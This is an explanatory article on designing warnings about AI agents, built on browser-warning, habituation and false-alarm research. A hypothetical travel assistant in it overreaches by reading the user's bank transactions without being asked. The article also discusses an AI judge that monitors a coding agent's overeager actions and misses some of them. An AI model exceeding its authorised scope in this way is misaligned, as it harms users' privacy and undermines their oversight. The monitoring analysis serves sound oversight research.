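# Designing warnings about AI behaviour that people act on

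## What a warning is and what counts as acting on it

A warning is a message that tells someone of a possible harm in time to avoid or limit it. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* traces research on warnings back to at least 1904, when Yale University began experiments on the best colours for railway signals. Red, yellow and green became the standard in 1908. Psychologists later studied labels on medicines, pesticides and machinery, and from the early 2000s computer scientists studied the messages that web browsers show before a dangerous page.

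AI agents pose a new kind of hazard. An agent is a program that carries out a task for someone by taking actions itself, such as opening websites, reading files or sending email. It can overreach by doing something beyond what the user asked for. People learn of such risks from permission prompts, disclaimers, and alerts that one AI system writes about another. Much of what researchers know about whether people heed such messages comes from older technology, especially browsers.

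Suppose someone asks a travel-planning assistant to find a week's holiday at a sensible price. The assistant can use the person's browser, including the bank account open in another tab, and it is about to read the transactions, perhaps to estimate what the person can afford. The person never asked for that. A second AI system, which monitors the assistant, displays "Warning: this assistant may be unsafe." This is a bare alert, a warning that gives no reason.

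### Warnings and other messages

Several other messages could appear on the same screen and look like a warning. "Your hotel comparison is ready" is a notification, which reports an event and implies no harm. "Allow the assistant to open your bank's website?" is a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. The small print under the chat box saying that AI can make mistakes is a standing disclaimer. It mentions a possible harm, but it stays the same whether the assistant is looking up museum hours or reading bank records, so it gives the user no reason to act at one moment rather than another. An advisory is a warning that describes how a system has behaved or may behave, for the people who use, supervise or maintain it. For example, a message that this assistant had opened bank records during earlier bookings without being asked to would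 be an advisory.

The categories overlap. For example, a permission prompt that adds "the assistant does not need this to book a hotel" is also a warning. The distinction still matters when counting responses, because a person who clicks "Allow" may have had no hint of danger and so has not necessarily overridden a warning. A disclaimer usually offers nothing to click, so usage records cannot show whether it changed anything.

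Cranor also places messages on a scale from passive to active. A passive message may only change the colour of an icon, while the most active kind stops the user's task until the user responds. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) describe warnings as one of several ways to control a hazard, and Cranor reports the common advice to use them only where designers cannot feasibly protect people in some other way. If the travel assistant does not need access to the bank account, the better design denies it access, so no warning is needed.

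### Where a warning can fail

Michael Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, proposed a model of what has to happen between a warning and a change in behaviour. Mayhorn and Wogalter call it the communication-human information processing model in *Preface to the Special Issue*. A source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, who has to notice it and keep paying attention to it. Then come comprehension, beliefs, motivation and finally behaviour. The process can fail at any stage, and the surroundings and the receiver's characteristics affect all of it.

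Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, used the model to find out where browser warnings about phishing failed. Phishing is a fraud that imitates a trusted company to steal passwords. Sixty people in Pittsburgh, who believed they were in a study of shopping, bought small items from Amazon and eBay with their own cards. The researchers then sent them fake Amazon and eBay emails that linked to fake login pages. All twenty Firefox users heeded the browser's warning. Nine of the twenty people who had Internet Explorer's full-page warning typed in their details anyway, as did nine of the ten who had its small pop-up and nine of the ten who had no warning.

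The pop-up failed mostly at the start. It could take five seconds to appear, and any keystroke dismissed it, so six of the ten people missed it at least once while typing. The monitor's warning about the travel assistant would fail the same way if it appeared in a corner while the user was comparing flights.

A user who notices the line still has to work out what it means. "Unsafe" could refer to a virus, a fraudulent hotel or a leak of private data, and only the last is close to the intended meaning. In the phishing study, 17 of 20 Firefox users understood what their warning was about, compared with 10 of the 19 users who saw Internet Explorer's full-page warning. One participant thought the right response was to "panic and cancel my accounts".

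People who understand a warning may still not believe it. Someone who has booked four trips with the assistant without trouble may decide that the monitor is wrong. Egelman and his co-authors found a correlation of 0.76 between trusting a warning and obeying it (1 would be a perfect correlation), and all but three of the people who ignored a warning said they did not trust it. Several had seen Internet Explorer use a similar page for lesser problems, which suggests habituation, a weakened response to a repeated stimulus.

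A user who believes the monitor may still decide that stopping is not worth the effort, for example because the fare on the screen expires in ten minutes. Two participants in the phishing study trusted the full-page warning but reasoned that it would not have included a button to continue if the danger were serious.

The last failure happens after the user has decided to act. The user wants to keep the assistant out of the bank account but finds no control that does it, or presses "stop" and cannot tell whether the assistant has already read the transactions. Cranor added the receiver's capabilities to Wogalter's model because people are often unable to do what security software requires of them.

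The stages are a good checklist, but they don't describe how everyone responds to a warning. Two participants thought the websites were broken, so they closed the warning window at once, clicked the link in the email again, and repeated this four or five times before giving up. The warning protected them even though they never read it. Later field evidence also counts against looking for one main cause of failure. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, taken as they encountered a real warning. They had many reasons for heeding the warning or proceeding past it, which varied with context, and no single failure, including habituation, dominated.

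### Obedience and good response

Researchers usually measure whether people obey a warning by reporting one of two numbers. The click-through rate is the share of displayed warnings that people click past to continue. The adherence rate is the share for which people do what the warning recommends. For a browser warning, the two add up to 100%, so if people click past 30% of warnings, adherence is 70%.

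Obedience is the right measure only if the warnings are correct, and users can usually override a warning because it might be wrong. Akhawe and Felt (2013) explain in *Alice in Warningland* that a browser shows an error page users cannot bypass when an attack is certain, and a warning they can bypass when there is some chance of a mistake. The monitor in the travel example could also be mistaken. Perhaps the user did ask the assistant to check whether last year's hotel deposit had come back, and the monitor missed the request.

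Responding well to warnings therefore means stopping for true ones and continuing past false ones. Stopping for a true warning is a hit, and continuing past one is a miss. Stopping for a false warning counts here as a false alarm, and continuing past one is a correct pass. The table uses invented numbers for three groups of users, each of which sees 100 warnings, 20 true and 80 false.

| How users respond | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Adherence |
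|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always stop | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| They weigh each warning | 19 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 35% |
| They stop at random | 7 | 13 | 28 | 52 | 35% |

Adherence alone doesn't distinguish users who weigh each warning from users who stop at random, but comparing how often they stop for true and false warnings does. Users who weigh each warning stop for 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, a gap of 75 percentage points. Those who stop at random do so for 35% of each, so they have no gap. Users who always stop have no gap either, so by this measure they show no more judgement than users who stop at random.

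Whether always stopping is also a bad result depends on how much harm misses and needless stops do. Compared with weighing each warning, always stopping prevents one extra miss and causes 64 extra needless stops. It is better only if a miss does more harm than 64 interruptions, before counting any effect on how people treat the next warning. That could well be true if the assistant were about to empty the account, but it is much harder to believe if the assistant was going to look at last month's grocery bills. Four times in five, the warning stops people from doing something harmless, so it can be a bad warning even if everyone obeys it.

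Better warning design does not necessarily lead to better judgement. In an online experiment with 733 people, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* compared four existing security warnings with two redesigned versions of each, in high-risk and low-risk situations. Some redesigns improved people's understanding and increased their motivation to take the safest action, but the experiment did not show that people responded differently to high and low risk.

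### What people do with real warnings

Security specialists long assumed that users would click past almost any warning, and laboratory studies seemed to support this. Akhawe (then at the University of California, Berkeley) and Felt (at Google) tested the assumption against records of ordinary browsing. They collected data on 25,405,944 warnings shown in the spring and early summer of 2013 to Firefox and Chrome users who shared usage statistics with the browser makers.

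Firefox users clicked through 7.2% of malware warnings, which concern sites that spread harmful software, and 9.1% of phishing warnings. Chrome users clicked through 23.2% and 18.0%, respectively. The rates for certificate warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm a website's identity, were higher, at 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Earlier laboratory studies had found that 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a similar Firefox certificate warning, but in one of those studies more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory setting had influenced them.

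The malware and phishing figures are strong evidence that warnings can work. The list behind those warnings was almost never wrong, so obeying them was almost always the right response, and the ideal click-through rate was close to zero. The conditions were also favourable, because the warning filled the page and users only had to leave to be safe. The monitor in the travel example starts with no comparable record of accuracy.

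Chrome's 70.2% is much harder to interpret because many certificate warnings come from badly configured websites with no attacker involved, and Akhawe and Felt could not tell which ones. If most of the warnings were false, many users were right to click through. Chrome users do seem to have used some judgement, since they clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate.

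The gap between the two browsers also shows how much a click-through rate depends on what gets counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one faulty site but trusts a second and visits it nine times. Firefox would record a click-through rate of 50% and Chrome 90% for the same behaviour. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, so its count left out the warnings that people were perhaps most likely to obey. They estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The Firefox certificate figure rests on only 10,976 warnings, all from people testing a pre-release version.

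Google then tried to reduce how often Chrome users clicked through its certificate warning. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes a new version with simpler wording, a bright button for the safe choice, and the way past hidden behind a link marked "Advanced". In a 2014 field experiment, adherence was 30.9% for the old warning, 32.1% for the new words in the old layout, and 58.3% for the new words in the new layout, so nearly all of the improvement came from the layout. In a separate survey, only 49.2% of people who read the new text could pick the right threat from two options, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 37.7% for the old text. After the public release, adherence rose from 37% to 62%. People had become much more cautious, but the researchers could not tell whether they were stopping more often for real attacks.

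### Whether the effect lasts, and whether trust fits the warning

A person who closes a fraudulent email because of a warning has complied. If the same person later spots a similar email without a warning, the earlier warning may have taught them something. Chiantera, Arciulo and Di Nocera distinguished compliance from learning in their June 2026 review, *Cybersecurity Warnings as Safety-Relevant Learning Mechanisms*, and looked for studies that had tested for such learning.

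The reviewers found 17 studies that met their criteria, and none tested whether an effect lasted or carried over to a new situation. The immediate effect on behaviour was positive in five studies, negative in two, mixed in two and not significant in one; the other seven did not assess behaviour as the reviewers defined it. No study formally measured whether people's trust matched the reliability of the warnings, which would require comparing responses to true and false warnings, as in the table above. Three studies gave indirect evidence, and in all three people's reliance matched the warnings only some of the time. The reviewers also found no clear case in which researchers told participants afterwards whether they had responded correctly. Without that information, users have little chance to learn which warnings they should stop for.

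These gaps are real, but the review's search was narrow. It included only studies whose abstracts contained a word such as "learn", "train", "instruct" or "educate". Much research on adherence and habituation uses none of these words, and the Akhawe and Felt study is not among the 17. Chiantera and colleagues say that their findings should not stand for the whole field. They cite a longitudinal field experiment in which adherence fell as warnings were repeated, and experiments on how a warning's reliability affects trust in phishing detection, but none of that work is among the 17 either. Felt and her co-authors also measured adherence over time. It was 62% when Chrome's new certificate warning was released and 61% several months later, though most Chrome users saw no more than one such warning a month.

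## Habituation: why response falls when a warning repeats

Suppose the monitor in the travel example displays "Warning: this assistant may be unsafe" several times a week, each time because the assistant really is about to read something it does not need. The user reads the first warning and stops the assistant, but two weeks later closes the warning without reading it. This is usually called warning fatigue, a term that covers at least three causes, which call for different remedies.

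Habituation is a weaker response to a warning caused by repetition alone, whether or not the warning was ever wrong. Learned distrust means someone ignores a warning because earlier ones from the same source proved false or unimportant. Overload means more messages arrive than a person has time or energy to read, however new or reliable each one is.

| Question | Habituation | Learned distrust | Overload |
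|---|---|---|---|
| Does response fall even if every warning is true and important? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it recover after a break from warnings? | At least partly | Not from the break alone | Yes, if fewer messages arrive afterwards |
| Does it return when the same source changes the warning's look? | Largely | No | No |

Neurobiology explains habituation, and *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) applies that explanation to computers. The brain forms a model of something when it first sees it, compares later sights with the model, and responds less when they match. A changed stimulus doesn't match, so the response returns. The model also fades with time, as other memories do, which is why a break helps. Predictions about how a change or a break affects distrust and overload follow from their definitions and are rougher. For example, a user may forget the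 monitor's bad record during a break, or take a new design as a sign that someone has fixed the monitor.

Asking people why they ignored a warning rarely shows which cause was responsible. In a 2012 laboratory study by Krol, Moroz and Sasse, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those people later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. That answer is consistent with any of the three causes. Vance and his co-authors list eleven earlier studies of habituation to security warnings, seven of which inferred habituation without measuring it.

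### A falling response in the brain

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) showed people security warnings repeatedly during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity in different parts of the brain. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling after that. People habituated substantially less to a polymorphic warning, whose appearance changes between showings, than to a conventional one, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

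Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) developed twelve variations in a warning's appearance for *From Warning to Wallpaper*, which included an fMRI experiment with 25 people. Four of the variations held attention best: adding a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turning the background red, making the warning jiggle as it appeared, and making it zoom in.

People may get used to a warning about as quickly as to an ordinary message, even though the warning concerns danger. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) showed each of 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots of programs such as Word and Excel, six times each in random order. Warnings produced more brain activity than screenshots in a few regions, including the right anterior insula, which other studies link to anticipating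 bad events. In those regions, the response to warnings fell about as steeply as the response to screenshots, and it kept falling through all six showings.

To check whether participants were simply getting tired, Kirwan's team scattered 20 other screenshots through the session and showed each only once. In almost every region that had habituated, these new images still drew more activity than the last showing of the repeated ones, whereas tiredness should have weakened the response to all the images.

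### Five days in a scanner

A single session can't show whether people recover between warnings, so Vance and his co-authors scanned the same people at the same time each day for five days. They recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29 and lost one to a scanner fault. Each day the remaining 15 saw 260 images, including 160 warnings, for three seconds each. Forty warnings appeared four times a day. Twenty of them stayed the same, while the other twenty appeared with a different one of the four variations each time. Participants rated how severe each warning was, while an eye tracker counted their fixations, the brief pauses of the gaze on one spot.

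People looked at the warnings less as the week went on, with the average number of fixations per warning falling from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.31 each time an unchanging warning was repeated and by about 0.20 each time a varying one was, so variation slowed the decline by roughly a third.

People's response to the warnings partly recovered overnight. On average, they made 0.37 more fixations at a warning's first showing of the day than at its last showing the day before. The fitted decline over a day's four showings, for both kinds of warning together, was about 0.76 fixations, so they regained roughly half of what they had lost. The brain scans showed significant recovery on days two to four but not on day five. Response to varying warnings recovered no better overnight than response to unchanging ones, and the advantage of varying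 them came only from a slower decline with repetition.

### Whether less attention means less caution

These results measure attention in a scanner, which may not predict how people act on warnings. The participants were lying on their backs with nothing to protect, and they saw more warnings in half an hour than most people see in months. A weaker response could also be a sign of skill. A driver who passes the same stop sign every morning may barely look at it and still stop. Similarly, a user might recognise the monitor's message at a glance and keep the assistant out of the bank account without reading it. Vance and his co-authors raise this possibility themselves, and say that earlier work on habituation had assumed that less attention would mean less adherence.

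Their second experiment measured adherence on people's own phones. They built a website that looked like an independent Android app store and told students it had nothing to do with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to choose three of ten unfamiliar apps, install them and rank them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The researchers told students never to install an app that requested any of these four permissions, and each student had to pass a quiz on the four before starting. The researchers had secretly made sure that all the apps were safe.

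Of the 134 students who began, 102 stayed long enough to be included in the analysis. The permission warning always looked the same for 55 of them, while the other 47 saw its design change each time it appeared. There were 16 designs, half of them animated. Four were in use at a time, and the set changed every four days. Students saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, and about a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

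At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, the group with the unchanging warning rejected 55%, while the group with the changing warning rejected 76%. The students knew the rule and still rated the four permissions as very worrying at the end of the experiment (6.0 on average on a seven-point scale), but many installed the apps anyway. This is strong evidence against the idea that people stop reading a familiar warning but still obey it.

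In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning cut the odds that a student shown the unchanging warning would reject a risky app by only about 2.7%. But the average student saw 71 warnings, enough to lower the odds from about 8 to 1 in favour of rejecting to nearly even. With the changing warning, each repeat cut the odds by about 1.2%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejection, although the estimate is imprecise.

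The 21-point gap that opened up between the groups is good evidence of habituation, because only the look of the warning differed between them. Changing the look made no significant difference at the start, so the new designs were not simply more alarming. Students could also have learned to distrust the warnings, since none of the forbidden apps ever harmed anyone, but both groups had that experience, so distrust would not by itself explain the gap. The 11-point fall in the group that saw changing designs is harder to explain. It could reflect distrust, boredom with the task or habituation to the new designs.

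The experiment was still somewhat artificial, because it used students, an assigned task and permissions that Android does not really have. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* points out that people take more risks in laboratory experiments than in daily life, and this may be partly true of any study that people know they have joined. The exact percentages may therefore not hold elsewhere, but the comparison between the groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned students to them at random. Vance and his co-authors counted only responses to forbidden permissions, so their figures do not show whether the changing warning also made students turn down harmless apps.

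Response also falls less when people see the warning less often. Most users saw Chrome's redesigned certificate warning no more than once a month, and it lost almost none of its effect in the months that Felt and her co-authors followed it. This fits the recovery found in the scanner and app store studies. A monitor's warnings may hardly lose any effect if they interrupt a user once a month, but they could lose a third of it in three weeks if they interrupt five times a day.

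### Habituation to other messages

Keeping a warning rare may not be enough, however, because habituation can spread from one message to others that look like it, an effect called generalisation of habituation. The phishing study by Egelman and colleagues found a hint of this, but in that case people confused one warning with another. Routine notifications are far more common than warnings. One analysis of 40,191 Android users found that they received an average of 26 a day.

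In two field experiments and one fMRI experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues found that such routine messages weaken people's response to a security warning they have never seen before (*The Fog of Warnings*, December 2025). The response weakens less if the warning looks different from notifications or requires a different action from the user. They argue that because the effect is unconscious, it can occur even in someone who knows which message is the warning.

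An online experiment by much of the same team gives an idea of the size of the effect. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 people in the United States to say whether web pages showed a cartoon Batman or a photographed one. Participants had ten seconds per picture and believed that mistakes would reduce their bonus. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. Eventually a different kind of message, which seemed to be triggered by the web page, replaced the notification, and the experiment ended there. Half the participants saw this message after their first picture, before any notification, and the other half saw it after fourteen notifications.

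The researchers imitated four real Firefox messages, only two of which looked much like the score notification, and showed each imitation to about 120 people. The table converts the odds in their statistical model into the share of people who clicked through. An odds ratio of 2.60 means the odds of clicking through were 2.6 times as high after the notifications.

| Message | Looked like the notification? | Click-through when seen first | Click-through after 14 notifications | Odds ratio |
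|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Very much | 25% | 46% | 2.60 |
| Install a browser add-on | Fairly | 25% | 39% | 1.95 |
| Save a program file | Little | 3% | 3% | 1.00 |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Little | 13% | 8% | 0.59 |

After clicking on a harmless score box fourteen times, people were nearly twice as likely to agree to share their location as people who saw the location request first. They also responded to the request about 1.1 seconds faster. This helps link reduced attention to behaviour, because the same people both hurried and took the riskier option.

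To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed another 120 people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People responded to the duck no faster after fourteen notifications than at the start, so they had evidently not started dismissing everything that appeared on the screen.

The role of appearance is less certain. The four messages differed in the decision they called for as well as in appearance, and people may have treated a macro more carefully because macros are dangerous. The add-on result only just reached significance on a one-sided test, and so few people clicked through the program-file message that the experiment could have missed a sizeable change. People also responded to that message about half a second faster after the notifications, even though it looked different. The 2025 experiments are therefore more important, because they support the same conclusion in the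 field and also found that a distinct look helps.

These findings suggest that people may ignore an AI advisory that looks like an ordinary chat message. A person planning a holiday with the assistant might read messages such as "Your hotel comparison is ready", "I found three flights" and "Shall I continue?" dozens of times in an evening. If the monitor then shows "The assistant is about to read your bank transactions" in the same kind of bubble, with the same button underneath, the user may already be habituated to the warning the first time it appears. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used messages written by an AI system, but the conditions are close to those in the Batman experiment.

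The usual advice on interface design makes habituation worse. Apple and Microsoft publish guidelines and ready-made components that help developers keep their software consistent. Consistency makes programs easier to learn, but developers who follow the guidelines will produce warnings that look like everything else in the interface.

### Four ways to slow it

Changing the warning's appearance has the best direct evidence, because the app-store experiment measured behaviour over three weeks. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón had already found in 2007 that people ignored a warning less often in risky situations if its buttons changed places between showings. But the app-store experiment lasted only about as long as it took to show all 16 designs, so the benefit may shrink once designs start to repeat.

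Variation also has drawbacks. Vance advises in Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), a news report on the app-store study, that warnings should vary enough to hold attention without annoying people, and that designers should show as few as they can. Variation may also weaken security. If the monitor's warning never looks the same twice, users cannot learn what a real one looks like, and a fraudulent website could more easily pass off its own pop-up as genuine.

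Giving warnings a distinct, fixed look avoids that difficulty. The monitor could use a full-width red panel that nothing else in the travel program uses. This should protect its warnings from habituation to chat messages, but people can still habituate to the panel itself. If the program's makers also start using the panel for expiring fares, people will get used to dismissing it and be less likely to act on the warning about the bank account.

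Designers can also change what the user has to do. People learn a routine for responding to messages as well as learning what the messages look like. In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues call the usual routine "click to dismiss" and propose replacing the click with a swipe or a slider, so that the routine no longer works and the user has to think about the response. The 2025 experiments later supported the general idea. In the Fox School of Business article *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance suggests more theatrical versions, such as an unusual swiping pattern or a sheet of virtual glass that the user smashes with a hammer.

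In the travel program, the user might have to drag a picture of the bank account over to the assistant before it could read the transactions. That movement is unlike any other in the program, and it represents what the user is agreeing to. Only the risky choice should require this unusual effort, and keeping the assistant out should still take one click.

The designs described so far can make someone look at a warning, but the person may still miss the words that matter. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested "attractors", which direct people to the most important information in a security message. Some were purely visual, while others temporarily blocked the dangerous option to return the user's attention to the text. One version required people to highlight the key words before they could dismiss the warning, and Kirwan's team credits this with improving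 people's understanding of the risk.

The same researchers also had participants answer one pop-up repeatedly, then changed the text in one of its fields. According to Vance and his co-authors, only 14% of people noticed the change immediately. *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, compared four rates of showing the pop-up. Showing it more often cut the share who noticed the change at once to about a third.

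Forcing attention makes sense when the important part of a message is a few words that change. A warning that begins "The assistant is about to read your" might end in "hotel confirmation" one day and "bank transactions" the next, and a user who has to select those last words can hardly avoid seeing them. But selecting them takes effort every time, even when the monitor is wrong, so this method suits actions that could do serious harm better than routine ones.

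### New words in the same frame

An AI monitor can write a new message for every occasion, which the makers of browser warnings could not easily do. It might write one day that the assistant is opening the bank tab to estimate a budget, and another day that it is requesting access to last year's emails to find a passport number. If changing a warning slows habituation, this may seem to solve the problem without drawbacks.

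The app-store experiment suggests that changing a warning's words is not enough to keep people responding to it. In the group whose warning always looked the same, the list of permissions still changed from app to app. The students had reason to read it, because the instructions said they could lose their promised course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. Adherence in that group still fell from 87% to 55%. The pop-up with the altered text field also supports this, because most people did not notice at once that the words had changed.

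AI-written text probably does not prevent habituation if it always appears in the same frame. Users recognise the message by its shape and colour, and habituation sets in before they read enough to notice that the words are new. This is an inference from warnings with short, standard phrases. An AI monitor could write about the user's own trip and bank account, and a name or a sum of money might attract more attention than "record microphone audio any time" does. An experiment could test this by comparing how often users still stop the assistant after several weeks in three groups: one sees fixed text in a fixed frame, one sees fresh AI-written text in the same frame, and one sees fresh text in a changing frame.

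## False alarms and the reasonable decision to ignore a warning

Habituation weakens people's response even to warnings that are always right. Most warnings are sometimes wrong, and a user who has stopped the travel assistant for four false alarms may read the fifth warning carefully and still ignore it. Whether ignoring it is a mistake depends on how often the monitor is correct and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

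### How an accurate monitor can be wrong most of the time

The base rate is how often the dangerous event occurs among all the cases checked. The true-alarm share is the share of issued warnings that are correct, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. To get from one to the other, we need the monitor's two error rates: the share of harmless actions it flags (f) and the share of dangerous actions it misses (m). If the base rate is b, then a fraction b × (1 − m) of all actions produces true warnings and a fraction (1 − b) × f produces false ones. Therefore:

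true-alarm share = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

In 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that an AI judge checking the actions of its programming agent, Claude Code, flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent overreached. Suppose the travel assistant's monitor had the same error rates and checked 100,000 actions, of which 1 in 1,000 was dangerous. It would catch 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and flag about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 83 of its roughly 483 warnings, or about 17%, would be true.

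| Share of actions that are dangerous | True warnings per 100,000 actions | False warnings per 100,000 actions | True-alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

Suppose a monitor flags 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. The 0.4% doesn't tell us how many of its warnings are false, because that also depends on how common dangerous actions are. A warning is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by about 200 (0.83 divided by 0.004). But if those odds start at 1 to 999, a warning raises them only to about 1 to 5, so about five in six warnings are false alarms.

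If the assistant took 50 actions to book a trip, the user would see a warning about once every four trips and a true one about once every 24. Most users would see several false warnings before their first true one.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. That range matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the judge to catch overreach, but it barely affects the true-alarm share, which stays between 15% and 19% when 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Reducing false flags raises that share far more than reducing misses does. Halving the 0.4% false-flag rate would raise it from 17% to 29%. The base rate, which is a guess for a travel assistant, matters most.

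### What a 93% acceptance rate can and cannot show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts. If nearly all the actions are harmless, people who read every prompt would accept nearly every one, so the rate alone doesn't show that users approve whatever appears.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 prompts, ten concern dangerous actions. A careful group of users refuses nine of the ten, along with 691 harmless actions that they would rather do another way. A careless group refuses 7% of the prompts without reading them, so on average it stops fewer than one of the ten dangerous actions. Both groups accept 9,300 prompts, or 93%.

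To tell the groups apart, researchers would need separate acceptance rates for dangerous and harmless actions. They could ask experts to classify a sample of actions without seeing what the user decided. Dangerous actions may be so rare that even a large sample contains only a handful, so researchers could also add test prompts that request something clearly out of bounds. Users would consent to the tests beforehand, and accepting a test prompt would not trigger a real action.

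Ordinary usage records offer weaker clues. Someone who approves forty lines of unfamiliar code in half a second has not read them, although an experienced user may recognise a routine command that quickly. If people approve a larger share of actions as a long session goes on, and the mix of actions stays the same, they are probably paying less attention. It would also help to know how often people undo something they have just approved.

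Interpreting clicks on the prompt "Allow the assistant to open your bank's website?" would require the same data. Some people who click "Allow" will have asked the assistant to check a refund, so "Allow" is the right answer for them.

### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Even a user who is paying attention may have good reason to ignore a warning. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who reject security advice are usually making a sensible economic decision. The paper covers password rules, advice on recognising phishing sites, and certificate warnings.

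The argument begins with the time it takes to follow advice. Everyone who follows a piece of advice spends that time, usually every day, including the many people no one would have attacked. The United States had about 180 million adults online at the time. If their time was worth twice the minimum wage, one minute a day each was worth $15.9 billion a year. The wage is debatable, but the comparison can also be made in minutes.

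The benefit of following security advice cannot exceed the harm caused by the attacks it guards against. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours clearing up, which averages 2.2 minutes a year per user. A person who spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses would therefore lose 164 times as much time to checking as the average user loses to phishing. More generally, advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in a person's chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers.

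An average can be misleading when a few people suffer most of the harm. If most victims lose an afternoon and a few lose their savings, it is reasonable to pay more than the average loss for protection, which is why people buy insurance. Herley's partial answer is that American banks generally repaid stolen money, and that federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if the customer reported the loss promptly. But repayment cannot restore a deleted photograph, and it cannot make a leaked medical record private again, or someone's transactions after the travel assistant has read them and passed them to another company.

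Ignoring a warning can also harm other people, even when the user loses little. An infected home computer may attack other computers, and a careless employee may expose customers' records. The phishing calculation accounts for some of this harm. Herley estimated direct American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, even if users bore all of them, but indirect costs to banks could be much larger. For instance, resetting the passwords of a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers would cost about $48 million.

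The case against certificate warnings is that almost all of them are false alarms. Herley could find no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites almost never used certificates, so the errors people saw came from legitimate sites with faulty ones. However, Herley also observes that attackers preferred to do without a certificate rather than risk triggering the warning. The warning may therefore have made some attacks harder, even though it was almost always false when it appeared. If everyone ignored it, attackers might change their methods, and the low rate of harm that justified ignoring it would rise.

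The weakest premise is that users ignore advice because they have weighed the effort it takes against its benefits, if only implicitly. Herley argues that users judge the actual risks better than security specialists, who tend to talk about the worst case. But he also admits that nobody knows how often most attacks succeed, so users can hardly have worked it out. The app-store experiment also counts against a purely economic explanation. Changing the warning's design kept adherence 21 percentage points higher, although the effort and the danger were the same for both groups.

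Laboratory evidence also suggests that people weigh a warning's errors only roughly. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, measured what people would pay for warnings about a bad event whose base rate they knew. Participants' offers depended on the warnings' quality, but less than economic theory predicts. When the event was unlikely, they did not fully allow for the cost of extra false alarms. Their choices best fitted a rule of thumb that doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed events. If this carries over to AI monitors, which mostly look for rare events, people may choose an oversensitive monitor and only later discover how often it interrupts them.

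The argument is much more persuasive against general advice than against accurate warnings. Checking every web address takes time every day, while a phishing warning takes a few seconds when a suspected phishing page opens. For this reason, Herley recommends aiming security education at the people at risk. The browser records described earlier fit this distinction, since people obeyed most of the accurate malware and phishing warnings, but Chrome users clicked through most of the less reliable certificate warnings. A monitor whose alarms are true 17% of the time falls between the two, and the harm its mistakes cause depends partly on how they affect trust.

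### How much false alarms weaken later warnings

Repeated false evacuation alarms in Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, have led to learned distrust, also known as the cry-wolf effect. The mayor told Nautilus, in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, that each time he drove up to the evacuation site and waited, but "nobody's coming up." One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

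Much of the field evidence comes from tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of American ones are false. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio. It is close to the 83% in the monitor example, and it varies from place to place, so researchers can compare areas with different ratios.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, after accounting for factors such as tornado strength. But casualty records do not show who heard a warning or took shelter, so something else about those areas could explain part of the difference.

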